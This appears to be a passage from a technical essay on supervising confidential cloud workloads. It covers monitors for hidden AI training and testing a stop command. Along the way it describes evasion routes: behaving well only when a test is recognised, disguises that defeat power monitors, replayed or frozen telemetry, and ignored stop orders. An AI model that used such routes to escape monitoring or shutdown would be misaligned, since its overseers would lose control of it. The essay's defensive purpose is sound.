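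Real workloads rarely match so exactly, but a similar limit applies to near matches. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that permitted and prohibited runs give to any set of observations. It is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For any rule,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

If δ is 0.2 and the company accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of permitted runs, it can catch at most 21 per cent of the prohibited ones. To catch 90 per cent, it would need a δ of at least 0.89. Nobody knows δ for an encrypted workload, because δ depends on how well the owner can disguise the workload.

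A proof of confidentiality can make this problem worse for the supervisor. According to Amazon Science, the proof shows that an observer that can't tell two states apart before a step can't tell them apart afterwards. If the observer is the hypervisor, it can't distinguish two guests that differ only in their private memory, except by what the specification lets them disclose.

The power classifiers work because they use signals that such proofs don't cover. seL4's confidentiality proof, for instance, doesn't cover timing channels. An engineer who closed the timing and power channels to protect customers would also remove the signals the classifiers need.

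Feng Lin and Murray Wonham studied a more general version of the problem in *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1988). Their supervisor sees only some of a system's events and can block only some of them. Write *P*(*s*) for what the supervisor sees of a history *s*. A policy is observable if, for any two permitted histories *s* and *t* and any event *e* that could come next,

if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*), the policy allows *e* after both or after neither

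A supervisor can enforce exactly the permitted behaviour only if the policy is observable and events the supervisor can't block never violate the policy.

Suppose the support agent has prepared either a repair or an attack, and then sends an encrypted command to a customer's server. The company wants to allow the command if the agent prepared a repair and block it if the agent prepared an attack, but the two cases look identical to the company. Its policy is therefore not observable, so it has to change what it sees or what it permits. It could have a gateway decrypt the commands, or it could block all commands to that server.

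The condition also suggests a less drastic solution. The company needs to distinguish two histories only if it would treat the next step differently after one than after the other. If the guest is allowed to compute anything but to send data only to the ticket system, the company doesn't need to know what the guest has computed. This works for policies about what leaves the guest, but not for a ban on training, which the guest would break by training even if no data left it.

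The supervisor can also try to make two runs look different by intervening, for example with Monfared and colleagues' timed challenges. But if the permitted and prohibited workloads would give the same answers to every challenge at the same times, the supervisor cannot tell them apart from their answers either.

### Does the impossibility of a perfect hypervisor matter?

*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (Guri, 2025) defines a hypervisor as perfect if every program behaves exactly as it would on the bare machine and takes exactly as long. It proves that no program could detect such a hypervisor, and that none can exist on a machine with finite resources. This result applies only to hypervisors that are perfect in this sense, so it doesn't necessarily rule out reliable supervision.

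The impossibility proof relies on nesting. A perfect hypervisor would have to be able to run a copy of itself as a guest, which could run another copy, and so on. If each copy needs at least μ bytes of memory, *k* copies need at least

*k* × μ bytes

At some depth of nesting, the machine runs out of memory. The next copy then fails to start, or the hypervisor spends extra time hiding the failure, and a guest could notice either the failure or the delay. A shorter argument is that any hypervisor takes up some memory, so a program that needs all of the bare machine's memory won't fit in a guest.

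Neither condition matters to the cloud company, because its hypervisor may slow the guest slightly and does not need to be hidden from a tenant who rented a virtual machine. The theorem also concerns whether a guest can detect its host, whereas the company wants to know what its guest is doing, and even a perfect hypervisor might be unable to tell a repair from an attack.

A guest might behave well only while somebody is testing the monitor. It could recognize a test from a visible difference between test days and ordinary days, such as a probe that slows the GPU, so the company should run the same measurements every day and keep the test dates secret. Detecting a hypervisor wouldn't help the guest recognize a test, because a cloud guest always runs on one.

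### How much do 188 detections prove?

Trials are the main evidence for a detector. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the monitor misses each episode with probability *p*, and the episodes are independent, the chance of no misses in 188 is

(1 − *p*)^188

This equals 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/188) ≈ 1.6%

With no misses in 188 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.6 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a perfect score would have been less than 5 per cent likely. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound. With one miss, the bound would have been about 2.5 per cent.

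Stronger claims need many more trials:

| Independent trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 188 | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 188 episodes were probably not independent. Leaving out the 47 that began during an alarm gives 141 trials and a bound of 2.1 per cent. All the episodes also came from one GPU on one day, so a threshold that happened to suit those conditions would have helped in every episode.

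A standard correction for related trials shows how much this could matter. If trials come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose, for illustration, that the 188 episodes formed ten equal groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They would then provide only as much information as about 19 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 15 per cent. Repeating the test on other GPUs and other days would provide more information than adding episodes on the same day.

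The bound also applies only to future cases that resemble the trials. If one hidden run in ten used a new disguise that the monitor always missed, the overall miss rate could reach

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1.6% ≈ 11.4%

A dishonest tenant who discovered a disguise that defeats the monitor would use it every time, so the monitor would miss all of that tenant's training. Tenants don't pick their disguises at random from the ones a tester thought of, so no number of successful trials can bound this risk.

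The company can reduce the risk by paying a separate team, with full knowledge of the monitor's design, to try to defeat it, and by reporting how often the monitor misses the team's best disguise. Positive controls can still show whether a monitor has broken since its last trial.

### Testing the stop command

The company can test its stop command by fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. The proposed test uses a confidential guest that the company owns. The guest keeps its GPUs busy and sends a numbered message to an outside server every hundredth of a second. The last number to arrive shows when the guest lost contact, and a power meter shows when its GPUs stopped computing.

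| Test | What the company does | What a pass shows | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost telemetry | Unplugs one meter and freezes another at its last value | Both missing and frozen readings start the countdown and the gate's restrictions | The monitor accepts old data as new, or nothing acts on its warning |
| Stale attestation | Answers a new request with yesterday's valid report | The verifier checks that reports are new, and a rejection leads to action | An attacker could replay an old report |
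| Dead monitor | Ends the monitor's process, then restarts it with its detector frozen | A separate watchdog notices both failures | The heartbeat shows only that a program is running |
| Refused command | Makes the hypervisor reject the order to stop | The supervisor notices the refusal and uses another route | The company has only one way to stop a guest, or believes it has stopped one that is still running |
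| Timed drill | Orders a stop at a random hour without warning the staff | The whole process finishes in the time allowed | One stage is too slow, and the recorded times show which |

A frozen meter is harder for the monitor to detect than an unplugged one because readings keep arriving. Real power readings always vary slightly, so a long series of identical values should cause an alarm. The company should also test the monitor by replaying an hour of genuine readings. These would pass the check for identical values, and the monitor could detect the replay only if each reading were signed and numbered.

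NVIDIA's acceptance tests for attestation cover the start of a workload, whereas the replay test covers a guest that is already running.

A frozen monitor is easy to overlook. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* describes how AWS's enclaves, isolated compartments attached to a virtual machine, signal that they have started and how the parent machine learns that one has crashed or exited. A monitor that hung inside such an enclave might neither crash nor exit. A better heartbeat signal would require the monitor to flag a recorded example of AI training every few minutes, so that the signal arrived only if the monitor could still detect training.

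To check whether the hypervisor has refused a command, the company should rely on the guest's messages and the power meter instead of the hypervisor's reply, because a hypervisor could report success while the guest kept running. If the command fails, the supervisor can cut the network at the switch, which doesn't depend on the hypervisor, and cut the server's power as a last resort.

The timed drill measures a sum:

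total time = detection + decision + delivery of the order + time for it to take effect

If detection took three seconds and the stop command took one second to arrive and another to take effect, an automatic stop would take five seconds. If a person took ten minutes to decide, the stop would take more than ten minutes. Only the automatic stop would be fast enough to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, and only if the monitor recognised the danger at the start.

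The statistics for misses also apply to drills. After twelve monthly drills without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 drills without a failure, or almost 25 years of monthly ones, so the company should automate most drills and run them daily. To estimate how long a stop takes, it can use the slowest of 59 independent drills. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of future stops under the same conditions will be no slower.

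Some drills should combine two of the five kinds of fault, such as losing the monitor and the gate together, which gives ten possible pairs. At least one drill should leave automatic restarts switched on to find out whether a stopped guest comes back. The company also has to keep the gate's limits in force throughout, since a real attacker could exploit a monitor that is down for a test.

A treaty inspector has less reason to trust a drill run on a guest that the operator prepared. The inspector could instead choose a running guest at random, have the operator pause it for one second, and watch its power draw during the pause. This would test the command on real work with very little disruption. But an operator that obeys a one-second pause could still refuse a permanent stop.
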